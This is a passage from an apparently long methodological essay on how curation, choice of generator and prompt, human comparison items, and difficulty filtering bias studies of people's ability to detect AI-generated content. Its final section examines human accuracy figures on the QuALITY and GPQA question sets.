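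The reruns measure only the effect of choosing a picture, the last step of the researchers' work. The researchers had already improved many prompts by adding details such as a type of camera film, and had built procedures in Stable Diffusion to repair hands and faces. The reruns kept these improvements. Prompts clearly mattered, since accuracy on a curated image correlated at 0.53 with average accuracy on its reruns. A plain portrait of a blonde American lecturer tended to convince people, while a family photo of an astronaut with her husband and two toddlers did not. Compared with a casual user's first attempt, the researchers' work therefore probably had a larger total effect than the reruns suggest.

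A smaller uncertainty is that different people judged the curated images and the reruns, at different times. People who saw many obvious fakes in the second phase may also have become more or less ready to flag an image. One way to check would be to compare accuracy on the 149 photographs, which appeared in both phases.

### How far a choice between several outputs can shift the result

The effect of picking the best of several outputs depends on how many there are, how much they vary and how well the picker can judge them. Suppose people recognise a model's average image as AI-generated 75% of the time, and accuracy on individual images is normally distributed around this average with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. A researcher generates ten images and keeps the most convincing one.

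If the researcher can tell perfectly which of ten images will fool the most people, the chosen image's catch rate is the lowest of ten random draws from a bell curve. On average, that is 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected catch rate is 75% − 1.54 × 12 points, or about 56.5%.

A real picker sometimes prefers an image with a flaw that others will notice. Let r be the correlation between how convincing an image looks to the picker and how often it fools other people. The shift shrinks in proportion to r:

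expected catch rate = mean − r × eₙ × standard deviation

Here eₙ is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of n draws exceeds the mean. With a correlation of 0.5 and ten images, the expected catch rate is 75% − 0.5 × 1.54 × 12 points, or about 66%.

| Images generated for each one kept | eₙ | Catch rate, perfect picker | Catch rate, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
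| 2 | 0.56 | 68.2% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 61.0% | 68.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 52.6% | 63.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 44.9% | 60.0% |

The first few extra images matter most. Going from one image to ten lowers the perfect picker's result by 18.5 points, while going from ten to a hundred lowers it by less than 12 more points. Skill at picking can also substitute for generating many more images, since a perfect picker with five images gets nearly the same result as a mediocre one with a hundred.

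The effect of curation depends as much on how widely a model's outputs vary as on how well the picker chooses. If a more consistent model's images varied in catch rate by only 4 points, always picking the most convincing of ten would lower the catch rate by about 6 points instead of 18.5. As the bias formula implies, curation has the largest effect on models whose outputs range from obvious fakes to near-perfect ones.

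The calculation also gives a rough check on the image experiment. Kamali and colleagues kept about 15% of the images they generated. With perfect judgment, keeping the best 15% shifts the average by 1.55 standard deviations, almost the same as taking the best of ten. If the spread were 12 points, a correlation of 0.5 would produce a shift of about 9 points, close to the average effect estimated above. Other combinations of spread and correlation would fit equally well, so this doesn't establish how well the researchers judged the images.

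A reader can do the same calculation for any paper that gives the number of outputs generated and kept. "We chose the best of four" implies a shift of at most about one standard deviation, or 12 points in this example. The reader can't calculate a limit if the paper says only "We selected high-quality images", because the researcher may have looked through anywhere from five to five hundred images.

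### Faces chosen by pilot raters

Tucciarelli, Vehar and colleagues (2022) used raters to select the test faces for *On the realness of people who do not exist*. They began with 100 faces from a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator in which one network produces faces and another tries to tell them from photographs. Four raters judged how real each face looked, and the team kept the 50 with the highest ratings. Four other raters did the same for 100 photographs of real people. In the main experiment, the odds that participants called a face real were 1.77 times as high for AI faces as for photographs.

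The team said they were interested in the kind of faces someone would use for marketing or politics, not in flawed ones. But in *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) object that choosing especially realistic faces biased the experiment towards its main finding. Their own AI faces, however, had also been checked for obvious flaws.

The objection isn't decisive by itself, because the photographs had passed through the same filter. If the filter had made both kinds of face seem more real by the same amount, the comparison would have been fair. Keeping the better half of a pool is also fairly mild selection. Even perfect raters would shift the average by only 0.8 standard deviations, about as much as keeping the best of every three faces.

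Tucciarelli and colleagues tested the filter by showing 116 new participants 20 AI faces and 20 photographs each, drawn at random from all 200, including the discarded ones. Among the discarded faces, participants called AI faces real less often than photographs. Among the preselected faces, they judged both kinds equally real. In the team's regression, preselection multiplied the odds of a "real" verdict by about 1.6 for photographs and 2.6 for AI faces. Miller and colleagues were therefore right about the direction of the bias. The filter favoured the AI faces, presumably because they had more visible flaws to screen out.

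However, the evidence for this difference is weak. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the team reported no significant overall difference between AI faces and photographs when they analysed the discarded faces separately.

The preselected faces had seemed more real than photographs in the main experiment, but this time they seemed only equally real. This might be because the participants were different, or because seeing flawed AI faces made people more suspicious of the good ones. If the second explanation is right, curation affects how people judge an item partly by changing which other items they see, and a formula that gives each item a fixed difficulty will miss that part of the effect.

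### Choosing by length and adding mistakes

Researchers can also choose outputs for reasons other than how convincing they are. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2023) examines whether people can spot AI-written survey answers. In an earlier survey, 401 people had imagined buying a used car and explained their decision. Lebrun and colleagues took ten of these explanations and had ChatGPT write a matching one for each.

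The researchers tried several prompts before they found one that stopped ChatGPT from announcing its role or writing too much. When an answer was unoriginal or the wrong length, they asked for another, up to five times. If none was suitable, they kept the one whose word count was closest to that of the human text. Picking the most human of five answers could lower accuracy considerably, but word count may have little to do with how human a text seems.

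They then put each answer through Undetectable.AI, a commercial "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to evade detection software. The rewriting seems to have introduced mistakes, since the grammar checker Grammarly found none in ChatGPT's ten texts but 13 in the rewritten versions. It found 10 in the human texts. Forty-two students, mostly in computer science, then judged the ten human texts and the ten rewritten ones. The students recognised 73.1% of the AI texts and mistook 20.7% of the human ones for AI, for an accuracy of 76%.

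No student saw ChatGPT's original answers, so the experiment can't show whether the humanizer made the texts harder or easier to recognise. Rewriting that fools software may still leave signs that people notice. The rewritten texts averaged 71 words, against 58 for the human ones, and required a college reading level, while most measures put the human texts within reach of 13- or 14-year-olds. One rewritten text contained the word "Therefore" as a complete sentence.

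The choice of human texts probably mattered too. Lebrun and colleagues used the ten longest of the 401 answers, which ran from 47 to 76 words, although the average answer had fewer than 20. With each additional word in a human text, the odds that students judged it correctly fell by about 6%. People might therefore raise fewer false alarms with ordinary short answers, but none of the human texts was short enough to test this.

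Lebrun and colleagues published their procedure, including the limit of five attempts. Köbis and Mossink had called for standard selection procedures of this kind. Without one, a researcher who knows what result to expect can keep generating outputs until they look suitable, and nobody else can tell how many attempts that took.

### Do people post their best results?

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) openly selected the most realistic AI images and defended doing so. He took photographs of men and women from a large collection of captioned web images, used their captions as Midjourney prompts, and ran each prompt several times to choose from the results. The final set had 120 images, apparently half of them real. In 233 sessions of 20 images each, 165 people were right 53.8% of the time. They recognised 51.8% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 44.2% of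 the photographs as AI-generated, which gives a d′ of only 0.2.

Pavão acknowledges that the AI images are not a random sample. He accepts the bias because he wanted to test people on the hardest cases, and he argues that people who share AI images online usually choose their most realistic results too.

These reasons support different conclusions. If the images are the hardest cases, the experiment estimates performance near the worst case, and the paper should be titled accordingly. If they are typical of what people post, it estimates performance on posted images. The images could be both only if nearly everyone who posts an AI image chooses as strictly as Pavão did.

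There is some evidence that people don't choose the most realistic AI images to post. Kamali and colleagues describe AI images of world leaders that spread widely in March 2023, including Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket and Donald Trump under arrest. These had distorted hands and faces, and shadows that didn't match the objects casting them. People seem to have shared them because they were funny or shocking. Someone who generates four pictures may post the most beautiful or the most absurd one, which isn't necessarily the most realistic. So posters do select, but their choices may correlate only weakly with realism.

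Even strict selection may not make fakes hard to recognise. Posters on r/RealOrAI had reason to choose convincing fakes, but the community still flagged about 80% of the AI items in Elmas's sample. Ordinary users might not do as well.

The best-of-n calculation shows roughly how much Pavão's curation could have lowered the catch rate. With a spread of 12 points, choosing from five images with a correlation of 0.5 lowers the rate by 7 points, and a perfect choice from ten lowers it by 18.5. Adding these amounts back to 51.8% gives a catch rate of 59% to 70% for uncurated images. On these assumptions, people would do better than chance but still miss three or four images in every ten.

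That is well below some other results for similar images. In the data that Kim and colleagues analysed, people recognised 84.7% of AI portraits (80.4% of those from ChatGPT-4o and 88.9% of those from Imagen 3, a Google model). Curation alone is unlikely to explain the 33-point difference from Pavão's figure. The generators, photographs and participants also differed. Lack of time probably doesn't explain the low score, since Pavão's participants took an average of 7.3 seconds per image, and visitors in Kamali and colleagues' experiment recognised 77% of curated AI images in five seconds.

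A reader who looks for the word "random" in the methods section could easily miss the curation. Pavão's website drew 20 images at random from the 120 for each session. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which an app drew ten real and ten AI images per session from a pool of 210. Random drawing ensures that no participant gets a specially chosen set, and it spreads the judgments over many images. But if a researcher put only the most convincing images in the pool, every participant will still see only convincing images.

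Pavão's study also has too few judgments per image to measure precisely how deceptive the hardest fakes are. Accuracy ranged from 26% on the most deceptive image to 87% on the easiest. But 233 sessions of 20 images provide only about 39 judgments for each of the 120 images, so the standard error for a single image is about 8 points. Chance alone would rarely produce such a wide range, so some images were clearly harder than others. Still, the most extreme figures are probably exaggerated, and the image at 26% would probably score somewhat higher with new participants.

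Researchers could directly test the claim about posting by asking ordinary users to generate several images for their own purposes and choose one to post, then showing other people both the chosen images and random ones from the same batches. The difference in catch rates would measure how strongly users select for realism. Köbis and Mossink suggested a similar experiment with poems, in which participants would choose the AI text instead of the researchers. The result would probably depend on the purpose, since a user who wants to fool a dating site will look for different qualities from one who wants a funny birthday card.

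## Using the models, prompts and human examples at hand

A researcher who keeps every output still has to choose a model, a prompt, a subject and some human-made items for comparison. For convenience, researchers often use a model they already have access to, a prompt that works and photographs or texts from a public collection. Any bias from these choices is harder to notice than bias from curation, because the researchers can truthfully report that nobody picked the outputs.

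### The generator

The choice of generator alone can determine whether people appear good or bad at detecting AI images. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 photographs of the kind people submit in small civil disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators each made one picture from the description. The team did not curate the images and regenerated one only if an attempt failed. 136 people without forensic training each judged ten real and ten AI images. They wrongly flagged 35.8% of the real photographs as AI-generated.

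| Generator | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% |

The overall catch rate was about 65%, but it would have been about 54% without the two generators whose images were easiest to catch. Tan and colleagues took their generators from a public leaderboard, which ranks models by quality, not by how many of their images end up in disputes. Neither average therefore describes the fakes that a court or an insurer receives.

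They describe the results for the two hardest generators as indistinguishable from chance, but guessing would produce a hit rate equal to the false-alarm rate, not necessarily 50%. Participants flagged 48.5% of Gemini-3-Pro's images and 35.8% of the real ones, a gap of about 13 percentage points and a d′ of 0.3, which is poor but better than guessing.

Fakes from the same source can vary a lot in how hard they are to spot, so naming the source doesn't establish their difficulty. Korshunov and Marcel (2020), in *Deepfake detection*, picked 60 fakes from a large collection of face-swap videos that Facebook had released for a competition. They sorted the fakes by eye into five groups of 12, from "very easy" to "very difficult", and showed them with 60 originals to staff and students at their institute. People flagged 71.1% of the "easy" fakes and 24.5% of the "very difficult" ones, and correctly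 recognised 82.2% of the originals.

Korshunov and Marcel conclude that deepfakes were already realistic enough to confuse most of the public. Their evidence is a miss rate of 75.5% on 12 videos they chose because the flaws were hard to see. The catch rate over all 60 fakes would be no better an estimate, because it depends on their decision to make the five groups the same size.

Changing a single component of the generation method can affect how often people detect fakes. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested this in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024). They made 16 fake videos of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in two versions, one with a voice actor and one with text-to-speech software trained on the presidents' voices. The 302 participants caught 83% of the fakes with a voice actor and 72% of those with a synthetic voice, and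 recognised 86% of the real speeches. In a speech-by-speech comparison, the synthetic voice was significantly harder to catch in 5 of the 16 cases. A team that had a good voice actor but no voice-cloning software would have reported the 83% detection rate.

### How a study ages

After a developer replaces a model, people gradually stop seeing the old model's outputs. In the bias formula, the target weights tᵢ of those outputs fall towards zero while the study weights sᵢ stay the same. The difficulty of an item, pᵢ, can also change as people learn what AI content looks like. A published accuracy figure can therefore become too high or too low. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* presents its mean accuracy of 85.2% as a "time-stamped snapshot" and reports that the portraits are from July 2025 and the judgments from August 2025 to January 2026.

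Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (*DF26*, 2026) tried to measure the effect of newer generators by showing the same people fakes from three collections. Their own collection, DF26, contains short videos of one person speaking, made by seven recent video generators. The other two, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, mostly contain videos in which software has swapped or animated a face. In 232 sessions by an estimated 118 people, each participant judged five real and five fake videos from each collection, all silent and five seconds long.

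| Collection | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.8 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 27.2% | 1.1 |
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 1.3 |

The d′ values are calculated from the average rates. The judges were the same and the false-alarm rates were nearly equal, so the lower catch rate must come from the fakes. DF26's fakes are newer, but they also differ in kind from those in the other collections, because its generators create the whole scene. We therefore can't conclude that the fakes were harder because they were newer.

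Newer fakes were not consistently harder for people to catch. CelebDF++ includes fakes from a collection published in 2020, and people caught only 47.6% of those, fewer than the DF26 average. Within DF26, people caught 52.1% of the videos that Wan 2.2, released in July 2025, made from text prompts, but 75.2% of those from its successor, Wan 2.6, released five months later. The two sets don't quite match, because the commercial platform's rules kept the team from making videos of official statements with Wan 2.6. The generator with the highest quality rating of the seven, Grok Imagine 1.0, was also the easiest to catch, at 76.5%.

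The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", describes one of the ten combinations of generator and method that Shykula and colleagues tested. When the generator LTX 2.3 started from a frame of a real video, people flagged 25.2% of its fakes and 24.0% of the real videos as fake. They did noticeably better on most of the other combinations, even without sound. In an experiment by Groh and colleagues, people were 64% accurate on silent videos of political speeches and 86% accurate on the same kind of video with sound, so muting the clips may have removed much of what viewers normally use.

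### The prompt

Two researchers can get quite different items from the same model. Shykula and colleagues ran three generators in two ways, either giving them only a written description of a real video or starting them from the video's first frame.

| Generator | Catch rate, text prompt | Catch rate, real first frame |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 52.1% | 33.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | 45.4% | 25.2% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 42.7% | 46.0% |

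A real first frame lowered the catch rate by about 20 points for two of the generators and made no clear difference for the third. Each figure is based on only 96 to 128 judgments, but the two large gaps are about three times their standard errors. Someone who wants to discredit a politician has plenty of real footage to start from, so a study that uses only text prompts may overestimate how often people would catch the resulting fakes.

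The same doubt applies to the legal images. Tan and colleagues mention press reports of customers who seem to have used AI to alter photographs of goods to get refunds, but their fakes were new images made from text. An altered photograph keeps most of its real pixels, so the catch rates above may be too high for that kind of fraud.

A prompt with little information can leave clues that a text is AI-generated, which a more detailed prompt would remove. For each of their human-written articles, Russell and colleagues gave a model only the title, subtitle, length and name of the publication. The model had to invent the people it quoted, and 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's contained the name Emily or Sarah. One of the expert judges noticed the names, and the experts mentioned quotations in 22.3% of their explanations. A journalist who pastes in notes from real interviews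 would get an article without invented sources, which might be harder to recognise as AI-generated.

Many recent studies derive their prompts from the human-made items, so that the human and AI halves of the set show the same things. *Human Factors* gave each of 70 photographs to ChatGPT-4o and to Imagen 3, asked each system for a prompt that would recreate the picture, and fed the prompt back into the same system. This matching prevents trivial giveaways, such as AI portraits that are all of young people. It also means the researchers don't have to write the prompts themselves.

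But the details of the matching affect what a comparison between generators means. People recognised fewer of the ChatGPT-4o portraits than of the Imagen 3 ones. Each system wrote its own prompts, so the gap could come from how well it described the photograph or how well it drew the result. Tan and colleagues gave all six generators the same description, which mostly removes this ambiguity, though Hunyuan is a partial exception because it cut off long prompts and rewrote them automatically. Matching makes the comparison between real and AI items fairer, but it doesn't define a population of prompts, and neither study's prompts represent what ordinary users or fraudsters type.

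### The subject, and the reuse of image sets

How well a generator performs depends on what it has to depict. Miller and colleagues suspected that StyleGAN2, the face generator used in several well-known experiments, made White faces more convincingly than other faces, because about 69% of the faces in its training data were White. They reanalysed the judgments of 315 people from a 2022 experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid.

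| Faces | AI faces judged human | Photographs judged human |
|---|---|---|
| White | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Non-White | 50.5% | 51.3% |

People did no better than guessing on non-White faces and worse than guessing on White ones, because they found the White AI faces more human than the photographs. A researcher who used only one group of faces would have missed one of these results. The difference also helps explain why earlier experiments with the same generator, which used different mixes of faces, disagreed. Miller and colleagues add that screening the AI faces for visible flaws can't explain the pattern, because Nightingale and Farid applied the same criteria to every group.

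Miller and colleagues then repeated the test with 124 new participants, all White Americans, who judged 65.9% of the White AI faces and 51.1% of the White photographs to be human. The paper calls the effect robust, but the repetition changed only the participants. The 100 AI faces and 100 photographs were the same ones that Nightingale and Farid had used, so if that set happens to contain unusually convincing AI faces, they would have affected both results. Another 610 people rated the same 200 faces for qualities such as symmetry and familiarity, to find out why the AI faces looked human, so all three data sets depend on one choice of faces.

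Research on fake videos also relies on reused material. The Facebook collection that Korshunov and Marcel used has supplied videos for at least three other experiments, which Groh and colleagues describe. People did clearly better than chance on 166 of its videos. Köbis and colleagues (2021) used 11 of those 166 and did not find that people did better than chance. Lovato and colleagues (2024) found 51% accuracy, but they asked participants whether the person was real only after asking how likeable the videos were.

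A reader who counts these papers as separate confirmations or contradictions will be misled. Suppose a shared set of fakes is 8 points harder to catch than the fakes people really meet. Five papers that use the whole set will each tend to report a catch rate 8 points too low. Their average will tend to be just as far off, but it will look more certain because five teams agree. Papers that use different selections from one collection can also get different results even when the people tested don't differ, as may have happened with the 11 videos. To tell whether papers are independent, a reader has to compare the sources of their items as well as their participants.

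### The human-made items

In the legal experiment, the false-alarm rate depended on what the real photographs showed. People wrongly flagged 51.3% of real receipts but only 27.5% of real photographs of product defects. They also missed fewer fake receipts (29.1%) than average, so they were suspicious of receipts in general, not just bad at judging them. A study that used only receipts would therefore make people look too suspicious, while one that used only broken electronics, where they missed 43.1% of the fakes, would make them look too trusting.

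The most disputed example comes from poetry. Porter and Machery took five poems each by ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short poems in the style of each poet and used the first five it produced, without picking the best. Each of 1,634 participants judged ten poems, five by a named poet and five imitations. Overall accuracy was 46.6%, slightly but reliably worse than guessing. Participants attributed the human poems to AI more often than they did the AI poems.

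In *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that the ChatGPT poems are easy to tell apart from the human ones. Davis found that one rule sorts about 88% of them correctly: attribute a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. Davis devised the rule after seeing the poems, which inflates that figure. The rule also correctly classified 85% of 702 poems in a separate anthology as human, but it has not been tested on new poems by ChatGPT.

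The participants weren't using a rule like this one. Most of them rarely read poetry, and when they explained their answers, they described human poems as not making sense far more often than AI poems. They seem to have expected a machine to produce nonsense, and to have mistaken difficult poems for machine output.

The choice of poets makes that mistake very likely. Six of the ten had died by 1900, four of the five Chaucer poems were in Middle English, and several of the later poets, such as T. S. Eliot, are difficult for anyone to read. Davis suggests that readers might have liked the human poems better if they had been by more accessible writers such as Robert Frost, Rudyard Kipling or Dorothy Parker.

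This could push accuracy below 50%. Suppose people flag 60% of difficult human poems, 40% of easy ones and 48% of ChatGPT's. If 80% of the human poems are difficult, the false-alarm rate is 56% and accuracy is 46%. If only 20% are difficult, with the same readers and ChatGPT poems, the false-alarm rate is 44% and accuracy is 52%.

More accessible poets might not raise accuracy much further. Kipling and Longfellow wrote regular, rhymed and fairly plain verse, which is closer in form to ChatGPT's than Eliot's. Using their poems would remove one cause of readers' errors without necessarily helping them tell human poems from ChatGPT's. An experiment could test this by pairing the same ChatGPT poems with a new set of human ones.

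Davis also found an error in the ground truth. One of the "AI" poems for Chaucer consists of lines that ChatGPT copied from the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, so participants who attributed it to a human were right but were marked wrong. One poem in a hundred can't change overall accuracy by more than one percentage point, but it shows that a model's output can be text that a human wrote.

Porter and Machery hardly disagree with the main criticism. They propose in their paper that people preferred the AI poems because these were more straightforward, and Davis accepts that explanation. The dispute is mostly about the word "indistinguishable" in their title. The finding is narrower: people who rarely read poetry did not distinguish these imitations from these poems. Newspapers that reported it as a contest between ChatGPT and Shakespeare left out that restriction.

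### Separating the judges from the articles

Russell and colleagues report an apparently opposite result. Five people who often use AI for writing judged 300 articles, half of them AI-generated, and their majority vote was wrong about one. The 46.6% for poetry came from different material, different readers and a different scoring method.

Their first experiment helps to separate these causes because experts and non-experts judged the same 60 articles. The experts were 94% accurate, while the non-experts were 53% accurate, only about six points above the poetry result. Like the poetry readers, the four non-experts had no special experience with AI writing. Most of the contrast therefore seems to come from the judges, although nine people are a small sample.

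Voting accounts for the last few percentage points of the panel's accuracy. If five people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right 99.1% of the time. If each is right 53% of the time, voting only raises accuracy to about 56%. An expert who checks articles alone shouldn't expect to match the panel.

The five experts then judged four more sets of articles, which shows how changing the items affects the same judges' results. The averages below are calculated from their individual catch rates.

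| AI articles | Average expert | Weakest expert | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 80.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| o1-Pro | 79.3% | 16.7% | 96.7% |
| o1-Pro, told to avoid known clues | 74.0% | 0% | 100% |

OpenAI released the o1 model during the experiments, and Russell and colleagues added it. Four of the experts coped well. The fifth, who had caught between 86.7% and 100% of the earlier AI articles, treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Articles by o1-Pro contained both, and this person's catch rate fell to 16.7% and then to zero. The majority vote does not show the drop because the other four outvoted the fifth. An organisation that relied on one experienced reviewer could miss the same failure.

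One of the first five people the team hired did almost perfectly, and the team then recruited four more experts with a similar background. The first expert's score on the first set is therefore partly a result of selection, but the later sets were a fresh test. The recruits' high scores suggest that the background matters, but they don't show how common such people are among frequent users of AI.

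The human articles came from eight well-known American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. Russell and colleagues chose them for their consistent format and quality. The experts' false-alarm rate of 4.0% in the first experiment was therefore measured on edited professional journalism. A teacher who wants to know how often such a reader would wrongly accuse a student needs a test with student essays.

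### Averages over convenience samples

Combining the studies is a natural response to so much variation. Shykula and colleagues cite Diel and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 56 studies as evidence that people are near chance at recognising AI-generated videos. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, published in April 2026, gives no pooled accuracy for its 30 studies because they differ too much, but still concludes that people in general don't reliably beat chance.

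That conclusion rests largely on counting confidence intervals. The review gives intervals for 34 estimates of accuracy. Eight lie entirely above 50%, one lies entirely below, and the rest include it. But the review uses only the number of judges as the sample size, so an interval may include 50% just because there were few judges. In one study, two raters of application statements were right 97% and 99% of the time. With a sample size of two, even a perfect score has an interval from 34% to 100%, so the review counts this study among those that don't show people beating chance.

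The method also distorts comparisons between kinds of content. All three estimates for voices are clearly above 50%, compared with three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text. The review suggests that synthetic voices have more noticeable flaws. But many of the text studies had fewer than 25 judges and were unlikely to reach significance if the effect was modest, so the pattern is partly due to study size.

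The review does average one group of seven studies, on texts that readers use to judge the writer, such as personal statements and academic manuscripts. Weighted by the number of judges, accuracy was 58%. The two raters who were almost always right contribute about 1% of the weight. Of the 178 judges, 123 came from two studies, in which trainee teachers read school essays and university lecturers read excerpts in the style of German theses. An admissions office that applied the 58% to personal statements would therefore be relying mainly on experiments with other kinds of text.

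Weighting studies by their number of judges is standard practice and makes sense if every study estimates the same quantity. Here each study estimates accuracy on its own set of items, so the average is another Σ sᵢpᵢ, in which an item's weight depends on how many people researchers could recruit to judge it. No population of AI outputs has those weights. A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true result to differ between studies, but it doesn't solve the problem because it estimates the mean of the studies that researchers tend to run, many of which use GPT models and American texts because these are easy to get.

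Reviews could be more useful if studies published accuracy for each item, together with its generator, prompt and subject. A reviewer could then select the items that resemble a target population and weight them by how common they are in it. When studies report only one accuracy figure each, an admissions office will learn more from the two or three experiments closest to its own applicants than from the average of all thirty.

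## Selecting questions by difficulty and by known answers

Experiments on oversight tasks often use sets of exam-style questions. A model answers each question, a person decides whether to accept the answer, and the researcher checks the decision against an answer key. The people who build these sets usually keep only questions that people got wrong in a trial, so that the test isn't too easy, and whose correct answers they know, so that they can score each decision. Choosing difficult questions makes people look worse than they would on ordinary outputs, but requiring a known answer probably makes them look better, since it removes the questions on which even experts disagree.

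### How a trial exaggerates difficulty

Suppose three judges each have a 50% chance of being right on every question in a large pool, so that no question is harder than any other. A researcher who wants hard questions keeps those that at most one judge got right. Of the eight equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, one has all three judges wrong and three have exactly one judge right, so the researcher keeps half the pool. Those four patterns contain 12 answers, of which 3 are right, so the judges' measured accuracy is 25%, although new judges would score 50% on the same questions.

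This is regression to the mean, which also affected the reruns of AI images by Kamali and colleagues. In practice, a trial usually also selects for some real difficulty. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on half of the pool and 20% of the time on the other half. The same rule then keeps about 10% of the easy questions and 90% of the hard ones. The three judges score 16% on the selected questions, and new judges would score 26%. The selected questions are harder than the pool as a whole, where accuracy was 50%, but the first judges' score exaggerates the difference by ten points.

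Researchers can avoid this error by filtering questions with one group of people and measuring with another. Using more judges in the trial also reduces it. With only three or five judges per question, luck has a large influence on which questions are dropped. Kamali and colleagues dropped the images that visitors found easiest, but tens of thousands of people had taken part, so luck can have had little to do with the selection.

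### A pilot used for balance

Researchers can use a trial to remove items that are too hard as well as those that are too easy. In the trial for *Sure Enough to Share?*, 100 raters each judged 12 videos from a set of 58 short videos (32 made by AI and 26 by people), which gave about 21 verdicts per video. The team then fitted a Rasch model, which places item difficulty and people's ability on a single scale. A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. The chance is 88% if ability is two units higher and 12% if it is two units lower.

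The team accepted videos with difficulties within two units of the scale's midpoint. They also looked for videos with erratic verdicts, such as an easy one that a good rater got wrong. If a topic had no suitable AI video or no suitable human one, they dropped the topic. This left 42 videos in 21 matched pairs.

Accuracy on these 42 videos was 59.9% in the pilot and 62.5% in the main study, which had 973 participants. Chance could easily explain the difference. Accuracy stayed stable because the team had not favoured videos that raters got wrong.

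Accuracy would have been less stable between the pilot and new raters if the study had kept only the hardest videos. Pilot accuracy on single videos ranged from 25% to 88%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. With 21 verdicts per video, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, which accounts for nearly half of the variance. If 25% of pilot raters judged a video correctly, about 40% of new raters would therefore probably do so.

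Balancing the set did not make it representative. The team had already discarded AI videos that looked artificial overall, but kept some with small physical errors so that difficulty would vary. The 62.5% applies to the mix the researchers designed, and nobody knows how close that is to the mix on a social network.

### QuALITY: questions that hurried readers get wrong

Several experiments on supervising capable models use reading questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). The team hired 22 writers, many of whom had taught literature, to read stories and articles of roughly 4,000 words and write questions with four possible answers. Five readers then tested each question under time pressure, with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another 5 seconds to answer. Three to five untimed readers also answered it after reading the whole text.

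A question counted as having a known answer if one option won more than half of the votes from the untimed readers and the writer, and if most untimed readers found the question answerable and unambiguous. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 passed and stayed in the set. A question counted as difficult if most of the hurried readers answered wrongly or ran out of time. The 3,360 difficult questions form a subset called HARD. Writers earned a bonus of $1.20 for each clear question that the hurried readers failed to answer correctly, so adversarial selection began before any filtering.

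To measure human accuracy, Pang and colleagues then had three new readers answer each of 367 questions from 20 randomly chosen texts, with no time limit. These readers' answers did not affect the answer key. The majority answer was right for 93.5% of all questions, 89.1% of the HARD ones and 97.0% of the rest. A single reader would usually score somewhat lower than the majority vote.

Luck had more influence on which questions went into HARD. The hurried readers were right 48.2% of the time. If every question had been equally hard for them, at least three out of five would still have answered wrong on about 53% of the questions. The actual share was 49.9%. With equally hard questions, the original hurried readers would score 31% on HARD, while new hurried readers would score 48%.

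The questions did differ in difficulty, since the new untimed readers scored 8 points lower on HARD and the models that Pang and colleagues tested also scored lower there. But HARD must also contain many ordinary questions that hurried readers happened to guess wrong. Hurried readers also improved from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, so a question from the first round was more likely to be labelled HARD than an equally difficult one from the last.

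### GPQA: questions that a web search doesn't answer

David Rein and colleagues built GPQA around a gap in expertise instead of a gap in reading time. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote four-option questions. Two other experts in the same field answered each question, and the writer could revise it after the first one answered. Three skilled non-experts also answered each question with unrestricted web access, spending over half an hour on average. Experts were right 65% of the time and non-experts 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

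The most widely used part of GPQA is Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both experts got it right, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake and admitted it. Most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong.

People often quote the 65% and 34% figures for the wrong set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of model scores, gives them for the 198 Diamond questions, and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives them for the main set of 448. The 65% comes from all the questions the team collected, before any filtering. The 34% can't be the original non-experts' score on Diamond either, because Diamond includes only questions that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly, which limits their score to 33.3%.

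The original non-experts' actual score on Diamond would be a poor guide to how new non-experts would do. Suppose non-experts had a 34% chance of answering each question correctly. If only the questions that at most one of three got right were kept, the original non-experts' measured accuracy would be 20%, which is worse than guessing, but new non-experts would still score 34%.

The filter biases the experts' scores in the opposite direction, because it kept the questions they got right. If we disregard the mistakes they admitted, the original experts' score on Diamond is 100% by construction. For *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI recruited new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

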